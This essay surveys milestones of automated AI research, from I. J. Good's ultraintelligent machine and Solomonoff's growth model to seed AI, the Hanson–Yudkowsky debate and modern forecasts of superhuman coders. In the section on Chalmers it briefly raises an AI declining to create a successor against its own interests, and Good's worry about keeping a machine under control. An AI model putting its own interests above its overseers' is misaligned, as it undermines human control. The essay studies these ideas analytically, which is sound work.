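# Milestones of automated AI research, from seed AI to the superhuman coder

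## The terms needed to compare milestones

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. AI research and development (AI R&D) consists of having ideas, writing code, running experiments and training models, and for most of the field's history people did all of it. Since the 1960s, writers have tried to name the point at which machines take over enough of this work to change the expected course of AI progress. Such a point is a milestone if someone has defined it well enough to forecast when it will arrive.

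In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Some milestones are now corporate targets. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and in that month it announced that it had one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern belongs to the same line of thought as Good's machine, but it is comparable to a junior employee rather than a mind beyond any human's, so its date is no guide to when such a machine might be built.

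### One turn of the research loop

Suppose a researcher at a large AI laboratory suspects that a change in the training method would let a model learn more from the same data. The team writes the code, tries the idea in a tiny run to catch bugs, then does a small training run and studies the results. Many ideas fail at this stage. The rest go through larger tests, and the best go into the next big training run, which produces the model that the company hopes to release. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine a typical month in which each team does about one small training run a week, and the chips run other teams' experiments while that team writes code or debates its data.

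AI research uses labour for ideas, code and analysis, and computing power, or compute, for experiments and training runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the labour into choosing and interpreting experiments, and implementing them. Skill at choosing and interpreting experiments is called research taste. The AI company Anthropic makes much the same distinction in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, while people still decided which problems mattered and which results to trust. People also still did some of the checking, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review became the slow step as the amount of code grew.

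Automation saves human time at each of these steps, but an experiment needs chips whether a person or an AI wrote its code. Experiment compute is the computing power that a developer spends on testing research ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that most of a laboratory's compute goes into the big training run. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about 10% of its R&D compute in 2024 on final training runs and 90% on experiments. That estimate defines experiments broadly, to include any training that did not directly shape a released model. Even so, it makes it plausible that a shortage of experiment compute is what will hold research back once coding takes little human time. Laboratories also need inference compute to run the AI systems that now do part of the labour.

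### Software progress and effective compute

A developer can make a model more capable by using more compute to train it or through software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods that get more capability from the same compute. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. They estimate that it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 for matching GPT-2, an early language model, at predicting text. The estimates they collect of the yearly gain range from 1.5-fold, for only the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold for the whole training process.

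Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so it measures gains from both on one scale. If a company triples its training compute in a year and its software becomes nine times as efficient, its effective compute grows 27-fold. That is three triplings, two of them from software, which is what forecasters mean when they say two thirds of progress comes from software. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses this scale and traces the idea to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra.

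A weakness of the scale is that its results depend on how efficiency is measured. Efficiency is usually measured downward, as how much less compute today's methods need to match an old model. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that it can also be measured upward, as how much more compute the old methods would need to match a new model. That figure may be far larger, or no amount of compute may be enough. The term "effective compute" is also used in different ways. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses it to mean the research work that a stock of chips can supply, in units of human researchers.

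Forecasters treat software apart from hardware mainly because software improvements can be put to use sooner. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) observe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a laboratory can put an improved AI system to work on the next one almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion would be an acceleration of AI progress through software alone, with compute held fixed.

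### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. It may be fast or slow. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next round of improvements.

People use "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and said in June 2026 that it had not reached that point. Others apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues remark that this definition would cover almost any technology in human history.

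A loop need not speed up, either, because the easy discoveries go first and each round may take more effort than the last. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set a separate test, self-sustaining acceleration. If algorithms become 1% more efficient while human labour and compute stay fixed, the rate of further discovery changes in two ways: existing techniques make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms make better AI researchers. Growth accelerates if these effects together raise the rate by more than 1%, and slows down if they raise it by less, even though AI is still improving AI.

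### Three measures of speed

Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI makes the people who use it. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (Greenblatt, 2024) defines an uplift of Y as AI help that is as useful to the company as having its employees work Y times faster. Coding uplift is the same measure applied only to coding.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster software progress goes with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine two versions of a project, one with AI help and one without, and allow neither to add much compute. If the version with AI help makes as much software progress in one week as the other makes in five, the multiplier is 5.

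Overall acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve compared with an earlier baseline rate, counting all causes. A company could raise it without any help from AI by starting to buy chips faster.

Suppose a laboratory's AI tools double the amount of code its researchers produce but help with nothing else, and coding used to fill half the researchers' time. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, models labour uplift in such a case as the multiplier on code output raised to the power of coding's share of the time. Here that is the square root of 2, or about 1.4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a rule of thumb that research speed is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a labour uplift of 1.4 gives a progress multiplier of about 1.2.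 Redwood Research estimates that software accounts for about two thirds of overall progress. The other third comes from larger training runs and goes no faster than before, so overall progress runs at ⅔ × 1.2 + ⅓, or about 1.14 times its old pace.

| Code output | Labour uplift | Progress multiplier | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× | 1.14× |
| 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× | 1.5× |
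| 28× | 5.3× | 2.5× | 2× |

Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code per engineer for the second quarter of 2026, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. On these assumptions, a laboratory would need 28 times as much code to double the overall pace.

The constants are guesses. Redwood Research also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, so a labour uplift of 4 could mean a progress multiplier from 1.5 to 2.6. Estimates of software's share of progress differ too. Greenblatt used two fifths in 2024, and Kokotajlo and Lifland used about half in 2025. With those shares, doubling software progress makes overall progress 1.4 or 1.5 times as fast, compared with 1.67 times for a share of two thirds. The arithmetic also leaves out research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that an AI with superb judgement about experiments could more than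 double software progress without speeding up the coding.

Even labour uplift has more than one value for the same worker. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pieces of code, until AI halves the time each piece of code takes. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. But the engineer still works eight hours and now writes four documents and eight pieces of code, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. The gain in value is somewhere between the two. The two figures differ more when AI makes some tasks so quick that people take on work they wouldn't have bothered with before.

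### Four questions for every milestone

The milestones differ in what they measure. Good's concerned the abilities of a mind, as did that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose "seed AI" of 2001 was a program that could rewrite itself. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, used a whole community of computer scientists as his measure. Others measured AI's share of the work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when a system would contribute more to its own improvement than its makers do, and the researcher Tom Davidson counted the tasks in AI R&D that AI can perform. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, looked for automation across a whole field of research, with no single machine at its centre. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" by its effect on the world. The former OpenAI researcher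 Leopold Aschenbrenner described an AI worker that a company could hire. Anthropic has recently used the rate of progress, treating a doubling of its overall pace that is attributable to AI as a threshold for concern.

Milestones differ in which humans they compare AI with. "Better than humans" may mean better than the median professional, the best one, or a company's entire staff. The comparison also depends on what tools the humans have. Greenblatt compares AI with top experts who have only the AI systems of January 2023, because if the experts deferred to a newer system, the AI would be compared with itself.

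Definitions of milestones differ in which inputs they hold fixed. An AI could match a good researcher, but no laboratory would rely on it for research if it cost a thousand times the researcher's salary. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore limit their superhuman coder to 5% of the company's compute, and Greenblatt caps the cost of top-human-expert-dominating AI relative to that of the human experts. I. J. Good fixed neither money nor hardware. Forecasters who hold compute constant are also asking a narrower question than those who let the chip supply grow.

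Milestones can also be compared by what their proposers expected to follow. Good thought an intelligence explosion would follow "unquestionably". Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not, if returns diminish or some input runs short, and that companies able to automate research won't necessarily do so. Chan and colleagues list four sources of friction: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. They still judge an explosion possible on the preliminary evidence. The consequences could also come before the milestone. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects to treating full automation as the threshold for danger, since AI that did all the execution while people set the direction could already bring a massive speed-up.

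| Year | Milestone | Proposed by | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Good | A machine that outdoes people at all intellectual work, machine design included |
| 1985 | Machine equal to a research community | Solomonoff | AI with the problem-solving capacity of the computer science community |
| 2001 | Seed AI | Yudkowsky | A program that can understand and rewrite itself |
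| 2014 | Crossover | Bostrom | A system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement |
| 2016 | Transformative AI | Karnofsky | AI brings a change on the scale of the industrial revolution |
| 2019 | Recursive technology improvement | Drexler | AI tools automate AI R&D across many systems and people |
| 2021 | PASTA | Karnofsky | AI automates the work that advances science and technology |
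| 2023 | Full automation of AI R&D | Davidson | AI can do 100% of the tasks, up from a starting mark of 20% |
| 2024 | Drop-in remote worker | Aschenbrenner | AI joins a company much as a remote employee would |
| 2024 | Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Greenblatt | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| 2025 | Superhuman coder (SC) | Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI codes as well as the best human coder, much faster and in many copies |
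| 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI does the whole job of the best human AI researchers |
| 2025 | Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between best and median |
| 2025 | Automated research intern | OpenAI | AI carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction |
| 2025 | Automated coder (AC) | AI Futures Project | AI can replace a leading developer's whole coding staff |
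| 2026 | AI-driven doubling of progress | Anthropic | AI help doubles the overall pace of the company's AI progress |
| 2026 | Self-sustaining acceleration | Cunningham and colleagues | AI keeps progress accelerating with no growth in outside inputs |

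## Machines that design better machines, 1965 to 2010

The ultraintelligent machine is the oldest of these milestones and one of the hardest to reach. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ...". Because machine design is one of those activities, Good concluded that such a machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". People would then never need to invent anything again, he argued, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

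### From general ability to design ability

In this argument, general ability comes first and research ability follows from it. A machine that outdoes everyone at all intellectual work also outdoes them, almost by definition, at designing machines.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is missing a step. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people, but concludes that it will design machines better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the step in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it can be no better than the best machine people are able to design. A machine that designs better than people do can exceed that limit, and so can design something better than itself.

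This gets us one new machine. For the second machine to design a third, more intelligence must keep bringing more design ability, even among machines far more intelligent than people. Each machine must also actually build its successor, and the improvements must not shrink to nothing. None of these conditions follows from Good's definition, although he was certain the explosion would happen.

Good's definition is also stricter than his argument requires. A machine that was better than any human at AI research but wrote poor novels wouldn't count as ultraintelligent, although it could design better machines. The intelligence explosion could therefore begin before Good's milestone was reached.

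Good's earlier writings had come closer to a test of research ability. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, suggested that a machine would probably go from being our intellectual inferior to our superior if it could program itself. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI, lists the 1959 lecture as a source of the intelligence explosion idea.

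In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how engineers could build a machine that designs a better one. They would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for slightly more money, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he bet against it.

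In 1959 Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so only a short time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many. This turned out to be wrong, since AI systems such as Claude became useful for research well before they could do all of it. A single threshold can't describe AI that does much of the research but not all of it.

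### Solomonoff's artificial research community

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed seven milestones in the development of AI, lettered A to G. Milestone A was the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting, which he took as the start of modern AI, and the other six were still in the future when he wrote.

| Milestone | What it requires | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| B | A general theory of problem solving, creative problems included | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more probably 2 to 25 |
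| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | Problem-solving capacity near a human's, in the fields the machine is designed for | A few years after C and D |
| F | Capacity near that of the computer science community | About 10 years after E |
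| G | Capacity many times that of the computer science community | About 11 years from the start of the growth model below |

Solomonoff expected useful self-improvement to come before human-level ability, the reverse of Good's order. He had no working example. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko had done well in several areas, but Lenat could not get it to find good problem-solving rules for itself. Solomonoff thought the main bottleneck was the lack of a general theory, and he complained that the commercial success of expert systems was drawing bright graduate students away from work on one.

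Solomonoff's Milestone F depends on copying a human-level machine. He estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computer science. Training the first human-level machine would be expensive, but its memory could then be copied directly into others at very little cost. Ten thousand copies would have roughly the capacity of the whole field.

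His growth model describes what happens as these machines join the human researchers. Let *c* be the size of the research community, people and machines together, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. *R* is yearly spending on AI researchers, in units where *R* = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. The model has two equations:

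d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

In the first equation, the community grows by the amount spent times what each dollar buys. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone halved the price of computing every four years, so *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. A community twice as large would halve the price every two years.

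Dividing the second equation by the first shows how *x* depends on *c*: *x* = 1 + *A*(*c*² − 1)/(2*R*). Putting that back into the first equation gives

d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2

The community's growth now rises with the square of its size. For any positive spending, *c* goes to infinity at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the infinity point. He gave the wait until then as 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. An exact solution gives slightly shorter waits of 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore delays the infinity point by only about 17 years.

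To put a calendar date on it, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving every four years makes them about a thousand times cheaper, or $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on means *R* = 0.1, so the infinity point falls in about 2036. The model's equations give this path:

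| Years from the start | Size of research community | Computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,700 |

Almost all the growth comes in the last year or so. If prices kept halving every four years, without the feedback, the same budget would give a community only 4.3 times its original size after 11 years. With the feedback, the price of computing must be halving every 15 days by the time the community is a hundred times its original size, which is very hard to believe of hardware.

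Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity either. He took it as a sign that the equations break down near that point. He still thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely, which was enough for Milestone G. He compared the effect to a century of inventions, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and computers, arriving in a single year.

He said the critical assumption was that the price of computing would keep falling exponentially. It had done so only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted he had only faith that more would be discovered. If each halving of the price took twice as much research as the one before, the same equations would produce ordinary exponential growth and no infinity point. The model also leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for chips to run experiments, because research speed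 depends only on how many researchers there are.

After finishing the paper, Solomonoff added two corrections that he thought partly cancelled out. His price for a human-equivalent machine might be 3 to 10 times too low. He had also probably overestimated, by at least the same factor, how large a machine would need to be to match the whole field, because the parts of one large machine can share all their information without having to talk to each other as scientists do.

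Solomonoff's Milestone F appears to be the first milestone to use a research workforce as its unit. I. J. Good was earlier if naming a research task is enough, since he wrote in 1951 of machines doing their own programming, but he never said how much of the work they had to do. Solomonoff also appears to have been the first to write down how progress speeds up as machines join the workforce. With this unit, partial progress can be measured. For example, a thousand human-level machines would be about a tenth of the way to Milestone F.

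Ray Solomonoff's scenario differs from the milestones of the 2020s in two ways. His artificial workforce consists of many machines already near human level in their fields, so broad ability comes before large-scale automation of research. His artificial researchers also make hardware cheaper, while most later forecasters worry first about software. *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (Grace Solomonoff, 2026) calls the infinity point an early version of the "singularity", the popular name for this kind of runaway acceleration.

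### Chalmers's premises

For the next quarter century, the discussion took place mostly outside universities, in popular books and internet forums. Chalmers wanted academic philosophers to take the argument seriously, so he set it out in a way that required opponents to say which part was wrong. He distinguished three levels. AI at least matches an average human. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

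His argument has three premises:

1. People will create AI, within centuries.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades.

Each has an exception for "defeaters", meaning anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban.

Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He was more cautious about dates than Good, who had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, and put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over one half.

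The second premise requires people to build the first AI with what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Brain emulation may not qualify, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning probably does, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning and have improved in both ways, which supports this part of the argument.

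The third premise restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. The first AI+ system is AI₁, its creator is AI₀, and δ is the gap in intelligence between them. If every system in the series creates another that is more intelligent by at least δ, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. To justify this, Chalmers needs a "proportionality thesis": when intelligence goes up, the ability to design intelligent systems must go up at least in proportion.

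Whether successive generations of machines reach superintelligence depends heavily on the thesis. If δ is treated as a ratio, each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, then reaching it takes 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

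The induction also leaves open how long a generation takes. At two years each, 49 generations would take 98 years. Chalmers notes that if every generation also ran twice as fast as the one before, the times would be two years, one year, six months and so on, and the entire series would fit into four years. He credits Solomonoff's paper with this idea of a "speed explosion". The speedup is a separate assumption from the growth of intelligence, and it works only if thinking is the slow part of research, because a faster designer still has to wait for a training run to finish.

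Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles into three kinds. One kind, structural obstacles, would prevent the loop from amplifying itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, though he thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped there. People might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, but the arguments for his first two premises count against this. Designers might also get stuck at a point from which no small change helps. He answered that very many paths are possible, and that designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a distant design without going through small steps.

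Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but his reply to it is his weakest. He pointed to Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over ordinary people in design ability made an enormous difference to what he could design. But this compares two designers facing the same problem, and the worry is that the next problem will be harder than the last. Chalmers made a stronger point when he added that a limited gain in intelligence, together with a large gain in speed, would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

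Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that amplifies itself doesn't bring other abilities with it. Here Chalmers dropped the assumption that intelligence is a single thing. His argument needs only an ability, *G*, that helps create systems with more *G*, and another ability, *H*, that people care about and that eventually rises with *G*. His examples were programming for *G* and a specific kind of reasoning for *H*. This reverses Good's order, because skill at building AI can come first and then raise the other abilities. Forecasters who watch for an automated coder expect something similar.

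Manifestation obstacles, the third kind, are the defeaters. Chalmers thought the most likely ones were motivational. Governments might prevent the research, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor was against its own interests. Good had raised the second possibility in 1962, and suggested letting a selfish machine enlarge itself instead of replacing it. Chalmers also counted shortages of energy and money as defeaters, but expected enough energy for many generations. Current forecasters treat compute as an input to research, so in their models a shortage of it slows every round of improvement but doesn't necessarily stop the process.

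Chalmers also noted that the loop could start with a system much less intelligent than a human, if that system could improve itself. He thought it unclear whether such systems would exist in practice, and the one theoretical design he cited, Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" of 2003, had never been built. Yudkowsky's seed AI, proposed in 2001, was an attempt to start the loop from below human level.

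## Seed AI

A seed AI is a program that can understand its own design, change it, and use any ability it gains to make the next change. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion required a machine better than people at everything, but a seed AI may start well below human level.

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" and later worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit created in 2000 to pursue seed AI. The term predates his 2001 document *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) announced a half-finished web page on self-enhancing AI, with "The Art of Seed AIs" as one of its alternative titles.

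### Understanding, changing, reusing

A year later, the mailing list post *Re: AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999) briefly defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or became intelligent enough to invent nanotechnology.

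Many programs meet part of this definition. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to hide from detection software, but the new code does the same job as the old. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can also optimise its own source code. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) suggests that the compiler might gain 20% in speed on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. The gains would stop because running faster doesn't help the compiler find new kinds of improvement.

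### Why it could start below human level

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a system "initially dumber than human" that would redesign itself until it was more intelligent than people. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnological weapons would otherwise come first.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which reached print in 2007, gives Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a weak system to be useful. Computers have advantages at programming that don't depend on general intelligence. They don't get bored or lose their place, and they carry out long sequences of simple steps far faster than a brain can. Compilers had already taken over most low-level tuning for these reasons, though an expert could still beat them on a short piece of code.

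Yudkowsky also thought designers could give an AI a sense for code, much as people have a sense of sight. He compared a human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex, who has to work out where each dot goes. He thought an AI with this sense might program better than people while remaining worse than them at most other things. Claude does a large share of Anthropic's coding, which supports his view that skill at programming could come before skill at most other things. But current models learned programming mainly from human-written code, without a purpose-built sense for it.

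A less intelligent AI is a worse engineer and understands less of itself. Yudkowsky therefore expected a seed AI to begin with small components, using simple measures of success supplied by its programmers. He warned against relying on an unintelligent core to grow rapidly. In another post, *Re: AI: This is how we do it* (Yudkowsky, 2002), he guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, self-improvement 10%, and making the system "Friendly", or benevolent, the remaining 10%. On that estimate, a seed AI is hardly a shortcut to general intelligence, because most of the work comes before self-improvement can help.

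### From the programmers' work to the AI's

When an AI improves one of its own components, the quality of that component comes to depend partly on the AI's intelligence. If the AI later becomes more intelligent, it may be able to improve the component again. Yudkowsky called this "self-encapsulation". An AI that has rebuilt only a few small parts of itself will gain little from a second round of improvements, and there may be no third round. The more of itself it has rebuilt, the more parts each gain in intelligence can improve.

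He contrasted this with human culture. Knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains doing the learning stay about the same. Yudkowsky called such a process weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains make the improver itself more intelligent. He also divided the shift from human work to AI work into four "epochs":

| Epoch | What the AI contributes | What the programmers contribute |
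|---|---|---|
| 1 | Optimisations like those of a compiler | All design improvements |
| 2 | Improvements to a handful of components, too few to speed the project up much | Nearly all progress |
| 3 | A significant amount of improvement, and perhaps much of the routine work | Almost all the creativity behind overall progress |
| 4 | Improvements of roughly the same kind as the programmers' | More or better improvements than the AI's |

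The list ends there because AI researchers considered it taboo to discuss what came next. Yudkowsky still named two further epochs in the text, one in which the AI contributes about as much as people do and one in which it contributes more.

These epochs are distinct from a "hard takeoff", which *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined as self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and doesn't stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. Yudkowsky stressed that a hard takeoff need not begin when the AI first modifies its own code. He thought it would probably begin after the AI had a humanlike style of thinking, but well before it matched a human overall. The term "seed AI" therefore covers a long stretch of development, from a program that modifies its own parts to one that no longer needs its programmers.

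### Eurisko and the Gödel machine

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko was the nearest thing to a working seed AI. Its heuristics, or rules of thumb, could modify other heuristics, and it produced results that no person had in fields from game-playing to chip design. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI, though he later conceded that its results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) judged that Eurisko and AM, an earlier Lenat program, came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted before they "ran out of steam".

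Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* attributes Eurisko's limits to its inability to program new domains for itself. It argues that an AI must understand its own architecture to write new abilities, and can otherwise only optimise its optimisers. By this account, Eurisko could change itself and reuse some of the gains, but it lacked the understanding that a seed AI needs. Yudkowsky still included Eurisko's method in his 2001 plan, in which heuristics that improved other heuristics would run in the background while programmers built the rest of the mind.

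Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after it finds a proof that the change would serve its goal better than continuing to search. It searches for this proof using a formal description of its code and goal. A seed AI works more like an engineer, who designs a change, tries it and keeps it if it seems to work.

Proof protects the machine from harmful changes, provided its assumptions about the world are correct. But useful proofs may be impossible to find in any reasonable time. Yampolskiy groups the Gödel machine with brute-force methods that are optimal in theory but infeasible in practice. He also cites Löb's theorem, which implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove its own reliability unless it is inconsistent. This is a problem for a machine that must show it can trust a successor with the same rules of reasoning.

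### Whether the loop can run without limit

After decades of programs like Eurisko, many AI researchers dismissed the idea of unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall asked whether self-improvement was limited in all possible programs or only in the ones people had built. He used "universality" for a level of learning ability above which a program could improve itself without limit.

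There were reasonable arguments against seed AI. Chimpanzees can learn, but they will never build even a chimp-level AI. Every attempt to build an endlessly self-improving program had stalled. Any efficient learner also needs built-in assumptions about what it is likely to find, which limit what it can learn.

Hall thought the scientific community was the best counterexample. An individual scientist has a limited memory and lifespan and may hold on to a mistaken idea for an entire career, but science as a whole can drop the idea and has no obvious upper limit on what it can learn. If engineers could build one machine at human level, they could build a community of them. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement was possible but would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. This is close to Solomonoff's artificial research community, and it led Hall to expect a slower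 takeoff.

The history of science is good evidence against a fixed limit on knowledge, but weaker evidence about a closed group of programs, because science has also had growing numbers of people, better instruments and a constant supply of new observations. Hall also forecast that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming was among the first skilled occupations in which AI did a large share of the work.

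Another objection, from Matt Mahoney, is mathematical and concerns a program that writes its own successor without outside input. The first version and the number one million are enough to specify the millionth version. Writing down that number takes about 20 bits, so a million rounds of self-improvement add only about 20 bits of information. This limit doesn't apply to a program that learns from experiments. A program can also become much faster or more useful without containing more information.

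Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. He argues that if a program can turn itself into one that solves a certain problem, then it could already solve that problem. This works only if abilities a program could gain later count as abilities it has now, which would mean that a newborn can already do calculus because it could learn it later.

Yampolskiy's practical objections are more serious. A system needs some way to test whether its successor is more intelligent, and nobody has a good test for intelligence far above their own. Small errors that do no visible harm may build up from one version to the next. A system may also become too complex to analyse itself as it grows. Yampolskiy speculated that starting the self-improvement loop would take roughly human intelligence, and perhaps more, since people haven't worked out how their own DNA gives rise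 to their intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that a less intelligent system could start the loop, but his argument depends on the programmers doing most of the early work.

### UberTool and the 2008 debate

Yudkowsky's early writings on seed AI focus on intelligence, efficiency and computing power. *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998) argues that an AI's efficiency and computing power determine its intelligence, and that greater intelligence lets it make its code more efficient. Suppose the first seed AI is badly written and needs 100 times the computing power of a brain to reach human-level intelligence. If it then becomes as efficient as a brain, it can maintain that level with 1% of its hardware and use the other 99% for further thinking. A seed AI written well enough to run on a tenth of a brain's computing power would have no such reserve and could stay at human level for years.

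In *Re: IA vs. AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) guessed that any hardware able to run the first seed AI could also run an AI above human level, once the AI was writing the code.

He expected long stalls followed by sudden jumps, because each gain in intelligence would either be enough to produce the next gain or not. That division is too sharp, since an AI whose gains are only just enough to produce the next ones could improve slowly for a long time, especially if people were improving it too.

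In an exchange recorded in *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson challenged this picture by asking why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of easy, large improvements. He argued that people try the easiest big improvements first, and that most growth comes from many small improvements spread across a whole economy. Yudkowsky answered that earlier cases were no guide because they involved one thing improving another, as evolution had improved people, whereas a seed AI would improve itself.

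Ten years later they returned to the question in a series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can each help improve the others. It sells almost nothing and keeps the improved tools for its own developers, who use them to make better tools. It plans to continue in private until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why anyone should find a self-improving AI more plausible.

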